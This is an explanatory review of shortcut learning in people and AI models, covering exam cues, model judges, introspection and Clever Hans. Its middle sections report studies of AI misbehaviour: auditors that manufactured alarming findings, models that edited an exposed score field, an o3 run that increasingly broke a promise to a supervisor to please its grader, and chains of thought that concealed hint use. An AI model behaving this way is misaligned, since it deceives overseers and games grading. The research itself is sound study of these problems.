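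Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings between images and answers. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because the new images may have been harder to read. Counting how often the models still chose the original answer would be more informative. The models still answered about half of the altered questions correctly, far more than they could have by ignoring the new images.

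The cues also differ in whether they work outside the exam. A patient's description is just as useful in a clinic, so a model that relies on it has learned a valid cue. The length of an answer option is no use there, because diagnosing a real patient doesn't involve choosing from a list of written answers. Since this cue is absent in the clinic rather than reversed, a model that depends on it should lose accuracy without favoring any particular wrong diagnosis.

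All the named models now have successors, to which the exact figures may not apply. In Gu and colleagues' tests, newer models generally did better than older ones even under the stricter conditions, but the gains were modest. Wang and colleagues' 2026 results show that the exams still had the problem a year later.

### A tag that sets off web searches

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. If the grader scores only the final answer, a useless step on the way to a right answer doesn't lower the score.

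In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would learn to take such steps in response to an irrelevant cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where Python helps. In each training run, they added one tag, such as a line resembling a reference number from a web index, to every question of one kind. The tag did not indicate whether a search was necessary.

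After training, the agent received new maths problems, each with and without the web-index tag. The tag raised the rate of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on simple word problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. Before training, the tag had almost no effect. In an agent trained on untagged questions, it raised search rates by less than two percentage points.

A test of final answers could easily have missed this, because the agent made many useless searches but still usually solved the problem. On the simple problems, it was right 83.0% of the time with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it. Another tag, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy on the simple problems by 12 points.

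The researchers also added tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. These tags hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. This could be because the agent had made little progress in maths, although it had learned to search well and its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. It could also be because the programming tags were weaker cues. Yang and colleagues therefore swapped the tags, putting the programming tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths problems.

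| Questions that carried the tag in training | Tags that suggest searching | Tags that suggest programming |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, where the agent improved | 8 to 39 points more searching on maths | 0 to 4 points more searching on maths |
| Maths problems, where it barely improved | −1 to 2 points more Python on factual questions | 0 to 5 points more Python on factual questions |

The tag had a large effect only when it suggested a tool that the agent had learned to use well. Even the 5-point difference in the last cell may be unrelated to the tag's role in training, because agents trained without tags showed similar differences.

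Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes an agent more susceptible to shortcuts. Their results fit this, but the cause may instead be the change in the agent's behaviour during training. On factual questions, a search often made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so training strengthened searching, and the tag was present each time. In maths, the attempts that scored well may not have differed much from the others in their use of Python, so training would have done little to link Python use to the tag. Testing an agent that was already excellent at using Python before training would help to separate these explanations, because it would be competent but its use of Python would barely change.

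The agent seems to have learned the link between the tag and the right tool much more readily when the tag's meaning was already related to searching. Similarly, the Chapmans' students saw a link between eyes and suspicion that they already expected. But the agent did not imagine its link, because the tag did predict the right tool during training.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. With the formatting tag, searches on hard maths problems rose by 12 to 22 points when at least 80% of the tagged training questions were factual. At 70% and below, the increase was at most about 2 points. Yang and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In other runs, a second language model penalised every unnecessary tool call, which almost completely removed the effect of the tags.

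### Models that grade other models

The model that penalised unnecessary calls is a model judge. Developers use such judges because people can't grade millions of answers, but a judge can rely on spurious cues like any other learner. Judges are commonly suspected of favouring long answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

Length is often a valid cue, since a complete answer tends to be longer than a careless one. If the longer of two answers is better in 70% of the comparisons that a judge learned from, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will look fairly competent. But if developers use its scores to train another model, that model can raise its score by padding its answers, and length will stop indicating quality. There is related evidence from the medical exams, where models moved towards wrong options that had been made longer or more specific. But choosing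 an exam option differs from grading an essay, so the effect may not be the same size in both.

A model judge's bias toward an answer's position is easier to show than a preference for its own answers. If the judge changes its verdict when the order of two answers is swapped, either position influenced it or its verdicts vary randomly. A judge that prefers its own answers may not be biased, because a strong model's answers may be better. To show bias, researchers have to compare answers that are equally good by a separate measure of quality.

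Training against a judge can expose cues that nobody had suspected. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it either for how concerning its findings were or for finding a behaviour that the researchers had planted. In both cases it learned to cheat, by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established.

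An alarming report is a reasonable sign of a successful investigation as long as investigators report honestly. Once alarming reports earn higher scores, they stop being a useful sign. The judge's verdicts changed the conditions it was judging under, much as the typhoid doctor's examinations changed his patients.

Rosu and Wang got better results by having the judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include harmless models in the auditor's training. If every model in training has a planted flaw, "this model has a flaw" is always right, so the auditor never learns when to say otherwise. With harmless models in half of the training, the auditor rarely raised false alarms, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, on their overall measure.

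Other shortcuts can raise a model's score from an automatic grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to overstate their confidence, to copy text that raised their scores, or to change a score field the researchers had left exposed. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

### The grader's preference as a cue

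A model might learn each of these tricks separately. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The paper compares it with the pneumonia network that could use the hospital as a cue, and with a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

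A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, researchers need a cue-conflict test, in which the grader and the user disagree. They could state the disagreement in a prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose the user's preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

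Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models had learned about their graders. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader prefers one style of writing a program and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. None of the documents describe how a model responds. The measure is:

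grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it

In each case, the grader and the other party have opposite preferences. A gap of zero means that swapping these preferences makes no difference, and a positive gap means that the model tends to do what the grader prefers. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the developer. On short programming tasks, the gap was in the expected direction for all three.

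They then tested OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, at different stages of a training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader on questions of programming style, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a second test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

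| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because both versions reduced promise-breaking in the early model. This makes it harder to compare single percentages between stages, but much less so to compare the gaps.

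In a simpler example from the same team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The summary distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without using any information about its grader. But the two often seem to occur together. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat had an average grader gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original.

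Tests of newer models suggest the same thing, though they measure grader awareness or cheating rather than the grader gap. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the prompt did not mention grading. They also cite METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested.

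### Why more varied training may not help

A cue tied to one collection of data stops working when the data change. If developers add X-rays from many hospitals that have the same rate of pneumonia, the hospital no longer predicts pneumonia, and a network gains nothing by using it. But varying the training tasks doesn't stop the grader's preference from predicting reward, because the grader decides what counts as success in every task.

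The grader's preference is a perfect cue to reward, while the developer's intention is an imperfect one. Whenever a flawed grader rewards something the developer didn't want, a model that follows the developer's intention earns less reward. The grader's preference is spurious only because the target setting extends beyond training to work that nobody grades and work where the grader can't tell a good result from one that merely looks good.

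Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes one possible pressure in its hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

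A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally, and a trick that works in only one of them gives an advantage of 1 unit there. Training strengthens the trick in 1% of cases, so its average advantage is 0.01 units. Working out what the grader rewards might give an advantage of only 0.1 units, but it does so in every kind of task, so its average is ten times as high. With only five kinds of task, the narrow trick would average 0.2 units, and training would strengthen it faster.

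A general strategy can become common during training even if it is rare at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics in which the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), grow at a rate proportional to its advantage in reward, where *p* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour. If the advantage stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1 of 10,000 attempts needs only about twice as much training to reach 50% as one that starts in 1 of 100. Training can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears. In the report's tests, measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards.

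A trait can also spread without contributing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under selection. Part of that change depends on the covariance between the trait and success, whatever the reason for it. The researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to maths problems and tracked features of its internal activity, keeping the layers that produced those features fixed. The equation accurately accounted for changes in the features' average strength. The web-index tag may have gained its influence similarly, by being present whenever searching helped.

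The evidence that more varied training increases reward-seeking is still mostly theoretical. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out less likely, but the model was built to study that possibility. Reward-seeking increased as training continued in the o3 run, but this doesn't show that more varied training caused the increase.

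The increase may also not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. A direct test of the hypothesis would train copies of one open model for the same length of time, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure the grader gap in each.

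## Can an expert or a model say which cue it used?

Asking an expert or a language model which cue they rely on helps only if the answer is accurate. If the ward doctor correctly answers "the rash", a colleague at the clinic can explain that the rash usually means something else there. To test whether such answers are accurate, researchers have changed a cue and checked whether people or models report its influence.

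### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a judgement by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

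In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mother used Tide. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports with a ratio:

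awareness ratio = people who reported an influence / people who were influenced

The second number is an estimate, because nobody can tell which students would have thought of Tide anyway. Suppose that 20 of 100 students name Tide after learning the pair, and 10 of 100 name it without learning the pair. The pair then influenced about 10 students. If 15 report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 150%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so some influences went unreported, and others were reported by far more people than the estimated number affected.

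Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

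The famous stocking study is weaker evidence than it appears. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position was correlated with people's choices but may not have been the basis for them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers wait to choose until they have seen the later items. A shopper who compared the fabrics in order and settled on the last pair could truthfully deny caring where it lay. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and that introspection can fairly be judged only on reports of the process. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help someone looking for a spurious cue, who needs to know the cause.

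### Do people know more than an outsider?

A person can name the cue they used just because it is the obvious one, without insight into their own judgment. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long file about a job applicant. Five details varied between files, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. People who had not read a file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The table shows the correlations.

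| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders (0.98). On the other three qualities, both groups were about equally wrong. This suggests that both drew on the same common beliefs about what affects people's opinions.

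The test was hard, however. It correlated only five details, and it measured the actual effects as differences between groups. No reader saw the file both with and without the spilled coffee, so each had to imagine how she would otherwise have rated the applicant. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

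### Stated and fitted weights

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying people one at a time. They ask each person to judge many cases, find the cue weights that best reproduce those judgements, and compare them with the weights the person claims to use.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that these experts could have stated fairly accurate weights before seeing any cases, because their training had taught them which factors should matter. If so, experts' reports are least reliable for cues they learned from experience rather than training, which could include the ward doctor's rash.

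Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit*, asked 36 Canadian physicians to judge how likely 32 hypothetical heart patients were to benefit from a rehabilitation programme. The patients varied in sex, age, type of heart procedure, muscle or joint pain, and motivation. The physicians had only modest insight into their own judgements. Overall, they rated women as less likely than men to benefit, and about one in three seemed unaware of their bias. They also agreed more in how they described their judgements than in how they made them, as one would expect if the descriptions came partly from shared training.

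*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much more self-knowledge in ordinary people. Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Decision scientists who heard about the experiments with homes had predicted 0.44 on average.

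Only 40% of these participants added up all the attributes, although earlier studies had assumed that everyone does. The others used simpler methods, and about half of those choosing homes considered only one attribute. A single attribute is easy to report, but leaving these people out lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing outsiders all of another person's choices and paying them for working out the weights accurately. The outsiders' correlations were 0.17 lower than the choosers' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to have known something about their choices that they couldn't have worked out just by watching themselves.

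These participants had good conditions for reporting accurately, because they were told to notice how they were choosing and could see a list of the attributes they had to weigh. But an expert may use a spurious cue that nobody has listed. The residents who misread electrocardiograms, for example, were misled by a patient's resemblance to an earlier patient. Even people who know exactly how much weight they give each cue can't tell from that alone whether the cues will work in a new setting.

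### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

The chess players who missed a short checkmate because they had seen a familiar longer one said they were searching for a shorter one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet checked this in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) by tracking the eyes of two new groups of candidate masters, one for each version of the position.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that the players again found the shorter solution only when the familiar one was blocked. When it wasn't, their eyes kept returning to the squares in the familiar solution and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one.

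A chess player can look at a square for more than one reason, so gaze is an imperfect guide to thought. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), 17 experts and 17 novices saw a position in which the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at the part of the board it involved. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that area but often glanced back, apparently to plan how their move would affect the pieces there. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere.

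The players' accounts were partly right. Most said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first, and the experts had looked at that part of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average. Of the 16 who chose the familiar move in the first position, six had not ruled out that it led to checkmate, and the other ten thought it improved their position. They could explain why the move appealed to them, but players find it much harder to report that a first idea is influencing their search for a second one.

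### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could be better evidence than a person's later explanation, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the prompt contained several solved examples in which the right option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported answers in line with the cue. Only one mentioned the cue, and the rest gave reasons related to the question.

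Newer models that have learned to reason at length do better, but still leave out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and another was an answer in the question's hidden data. The count has three steps:

1. Ask each question with and without the hint.
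2. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
3. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge using the hint.

A model sometimes changes its answer at random, so the count of switches caused by the hint needs a correction. Suppose there are four options, and after seeing the hint the model switches to the hinted answer in 30% of cases and to the other two new answers in 10% in total. Random switching would then account for switches to the hinted answer in about 5% of cases, or one in six of those switches. If the model acknowledges the hint in 20% of its switches to the hinted answer, the corrected rate is 20% divided by 5/6, or 24%.

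Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer a hint pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Like the awareness ratio, this count compares reported influences with an estimate of real ones. But researchers can give a model the same question twice without it remembering the first attempt, so they can check individual answers. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups, because a student who has learned a word pair can't unlearn it.

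A simple hint may change a model's answer without the model needing to write about it, just as the word pairs brought Tide to mind, so a low count doesn't show that the model is concealing anything. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested this with clues so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The chains of thought almost always revealed that the model had used the clue. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about long calculations than about simple cues, and many spurious cues are simple.

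A model that often acknowledges planted hints may still fail to report other cues. The test covers only hints that researchers thought to plant, and a model may mention an obvious hint because it recognises a test. An acknowledgement can also be wrong, as when Maier's subjects credited the useless hint.

### What a heat map computes

Most image classifiers produce no written reasons, so researchers compute explanations separately. A heat map colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to the answer, and methods differ in how they measure this. One method calculates how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another multiplies that figure by the pixel's value. A third covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls.

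These methods measure different things, so they can give different but correct results even for the linear unit described earlier. Training gave that unit's strong cue a weight of 0.4 and its weak cue a weight of 0.2. The strong cue is twice as important as the weak one under the first method, which compares only the weights, and four times as important under the second, which compares the contributions of 0.8 and 0.2.

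A heat map shows where a network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. Surgical ink beside a mole is easy to spot on a map. If the map highlights the mole, the network could be using the mole's colour, border or texture. Some spurious cues, such as a slight blur across a whole picture, have no particular location for a map to highlight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training pictures, so they knew which networks relied on them. They then examined whether a user who didn't know what to look for could tell this from the explanations. They tested heat maps, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, and a method that lists the training pictures most relevant to an answer.

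None of the three reliably exposed an unsuspected cue, and they did especially badly with blur. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a spurious cue that the network didn't rely on. A user who already suspects ink can check whether the map highlights it, but a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that a network uses no spurious cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar criticism, that heat maps often give researchers an impression of a model but no claim that a test could disprove.

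### Reading and changing a network's internal activity

Newer methods examine the calculations inside a network. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They try to work out what each feature represents, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's answer changes.

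*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied related methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, it gave a standard explanation that didn't match how it had calculated the sum.

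In both people and models, one process can produce a judgement while another produces the report about it. The two aren't completely separate, since the people choosing homes knew more about their reasons than outsiders could infer, and a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer. But researchers can suppress one feature in a network, run the same case again and compare the results. They can't do this with a doctor, and eye tracking shows only where the doctor looks, not which cues affect the judgement.

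A network's internal activity can be hard to interpret even when researchers have access to it. Lee and colleagues describe a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If a unit responds to male doctors, researchers can't tell from these data whether it represents the profession or the sex. They would need examples that separate the two, such as a female doctor or a man with another job. Like a shortcut, an interpretation can therefore fail in a new setting because two things always occurred together in the data it was based on.

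Researchers used chat-formatted text to link a feature to refusing requests, but the link did not hold on ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also have the intended effect on some inputs but not others, or affect several behaviours at once. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a score for how much a single unit depends on spurious cues, and found that networks only partly separate these cues from others. Deleting the units with the highest scores could therefore remove useful information too.

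Designers can instead make a network predict named concepts first and base its answer on them. Lee and colleagues cite a model of this kind that became significantly better at assessing arthritis in knee X-rays after experts edited its predictions. But experts have to choose the concepts in advance, and the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

### Does confidence fall when the setting changes?

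Even if experts and models can't name a spurious cue, they might become less sure when it stops working. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a learner that correctly weighs background and shape in the learning setting is 99% sure when the two agree and 68% sure of the answer the background suggests when they conflict. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps these confidence levels in new places where shape is as reliable as before.

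| Where the pictures come from | Pictures in which the cues conflict | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning setting | 14% | 95% | 95% |
| A place where the background is right half the time | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| A place where the background is right in 5% of cases | 86% | 72% | 5% |

Confidence falls because the cues conflict more often, but it falls much less than accuracy. A learner that uses only the background would stay 95% confident in all three places.

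Real networks show a similar pattern. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating a network's confidence on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. As accuracy fell, confidence became a less reliable guide to accuracy. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, but this should help less when they have all learned the same spurious cue. The pathology classifier was also highly confident when it misclassified cancer as normal tissue because of the hospital's signature.

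Kahneman and Klein noted that people's confidence also depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent. A doctor who relies on the rash alone therefore gets no warning in the clinic, but one who also considers the patient's age and recent travel may find that the signs disagree more and more often. In the example, the share of cases with conflicting signs rises from 14% to 50% in the first new place, and a learner could notice that before finding out whether any answer was right.

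## Which tests expose a spurious cue?

If experts and models can't reliably report which cues they use, researchers have to find out by changing the cases. The classic demonstration involved Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with his foot, reading words and recognising musical notes. His owner, von Osten, believed that Hans could think. Sceptics suspected a secret signal from a slouch hat, eye movements or a hand in a pocket full of carrots, but none of them had proved it.

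### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't. In the adding task, for example, two men each whispered a number to Hans, so only the horse could know the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
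| Finding a given word among several placards | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 trials | 10% of 31 trials |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. Pfungst put large blinders on the horse to find out what it was. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could still see the questioner, and in 6% when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

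Pfungst then watched the questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches timed the jerk and Hans's response to check that the jerk came first. Pfungst could make Hans fail by suppressing the movements, and could get him to give any answer by making them deliberately.

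Pfungst's tests of the horse Hans are still a good model for testing a learner. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or a bad day would affect both equally. He showed that Hans failed without the cue, and he also identified the cue and used it to control the horse.

Less careful tests had given the wrong answer. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his unspoken thoughts, and tested this by blocking sound in some trials. Hans failed 95% of the blocked trials and none of the others, as von Osten had predicted. But von Osten knew which trials were blocked, and his head movements probably produced the result. When Pfungst repeated the test, Hans got some of the blocked trials right.

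An earlier set of blinders was too small to reliably block Hans's view. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see, which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner. In the trials where he definitely couldn't see, he was right 24% of the time.

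### What each test can establish

Researchers now use several tests of this kind on people and networks, and the tests can give different results for the same learner. In the earlier example of cows and camels, one learner uses only the background, another uses only shape, and a third uses both but relies on the background when the two conflict.

| Test | Background only | Shape only | Both, background first |
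|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the learning setting | 95% right | 90% right | 95% right |
| Remove the background | 50% right | 90% right | 90% right |
| Leave only the background | 95% right | 50% right | 95% right |
| Set background and shape in conflict | Always follows the background | Never does | Always follows the background |
| Change only the background | Answer always changes | Answer never changes | Answer always changes |
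| Move to a place where the background is right half the time | 50% right | 90% right | 50% right |
| Look only at pictures with a misleading background | 0% right | 90% right | 0% right |

Removing the background barely lowers the third learner's accuracy, because it can use shape instead, but a misleading background makes it answer wrongly every time. A removal test shows whether a learner can manage without a cue, not whether it will ignore the cue when it is present.

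#### Removing the cue

Black glasses removed colour from the wine experts' task, and cropping removed surgical ink from the pictures of moles. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran a similar test with sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained networks to recognise five sounds, such as applause. For each, one network learned from clips in which another sound, such as laughter, always accompanied it, and a second learned from clips without the other sound. The researchers then tested both networks on both kinds of clip. In the table, guessing would score 50%.

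| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | 80% | 90% |
| Bird and wind | 89% | 71% | 85% | 76% |
| Car and male speech | 90% | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Dog and clock | 79% | 80% | 82% | 86% |

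The network that learned to recognize liquid sounds from clips with a woman speaking did little better than guessing on clips without the voice. The other network did equally well on both kinds of clips, so the clips without a voice were no harder.

The bird result is less clear. The network trained with wind scored 18 points lower on clips without wind, but the network trained without wind also scored 8 points lower on those clips, so perhaps nearly half of the drop came from the clips being harder. The researchers had chosen different recordings instead of removing the wind from the same ones, so the clips may have differed in other ways too.

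Removal tests can also miss a spurious cue that lies in the same place as the core cue. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked parts of medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no such signs in the accuracy scores for eye images used to detect glaucoma, but a network may still use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye.

#### Leaving only the cue

The opposite test gives the learner only the suspected cue. For example, networks were given only image backgrounds, and language models answered medical questions without the image. A researcher could likewise ask a personnel manager to rate applicants from photographs alone. If the ratings match the manager's usual decisions, the photographs contain enough information to reproduce those decisions. But the manager may normally ignore the photographs and read the applications, so this test can't show which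 the manager uses when both are available.

#### Setting two cues in conflict

When two cues point to different answers, the response shows which one the learner relies on. The image of a cat with an elephant's skin tested networks and people this way, and the traces whose descriptions misled the residents were a similar test. Pfungst also created a conflict between cues whenever he jerked his head at the wrong number.

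The result applies only to the cue strengths the researcher chose. A person who relies on shape when the texture is faint may rely on texture when it is vivid and the shape is blurred. People may also notice that a case is strange and judge it more carefully than usual, which would make the test underestimate how much they rely on the cue.

#### Changing one detail

One test is to make two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compare the answers. For example, a manager might see the same application with two different universities on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a version for programs that analyse music, in which researchers make changes that shouldn't matter, such as slightly adjusting the balance of high and low notes. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because if the detail is irrelevant to the task, a change in the answer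 is a fault.

It is hard to change one cue without changing anything else. A different university may also suggest a different age or home town, and dye may slightly change how a wine smells.

#### Moving to another site

Testing at another hospital is the most realistic check because it includes changes that nobody thought of. Those changes also make it hard to identify the cause of a drop in accuracy, as the pneumonia network's results in Indiana showed.

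Good results at a new site don't rule out a spurious cue either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. If staff at both use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will do well at both. Testing at a new site can expose the cue only if the sites differ in that cue, and researchers who don't suspect it can't check whether they do.

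#### Comparing subgroups

Sometimes researchers already have cases in which the cue misleads, and need only score them separately. Worst-group accuracy exposed the problem with Waterbirds in this way. The test uses natural cases, but it needs enough of them. If a cue misleads in 5% of cases, a doctor who judges 88 patients will see about four in whom it misleads, and three errors among those four could easily be due to chance. These cases may also be harder for some other reason. For example, doctors who have rarely seen dark skin may find it harder to judge.

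### The lens model
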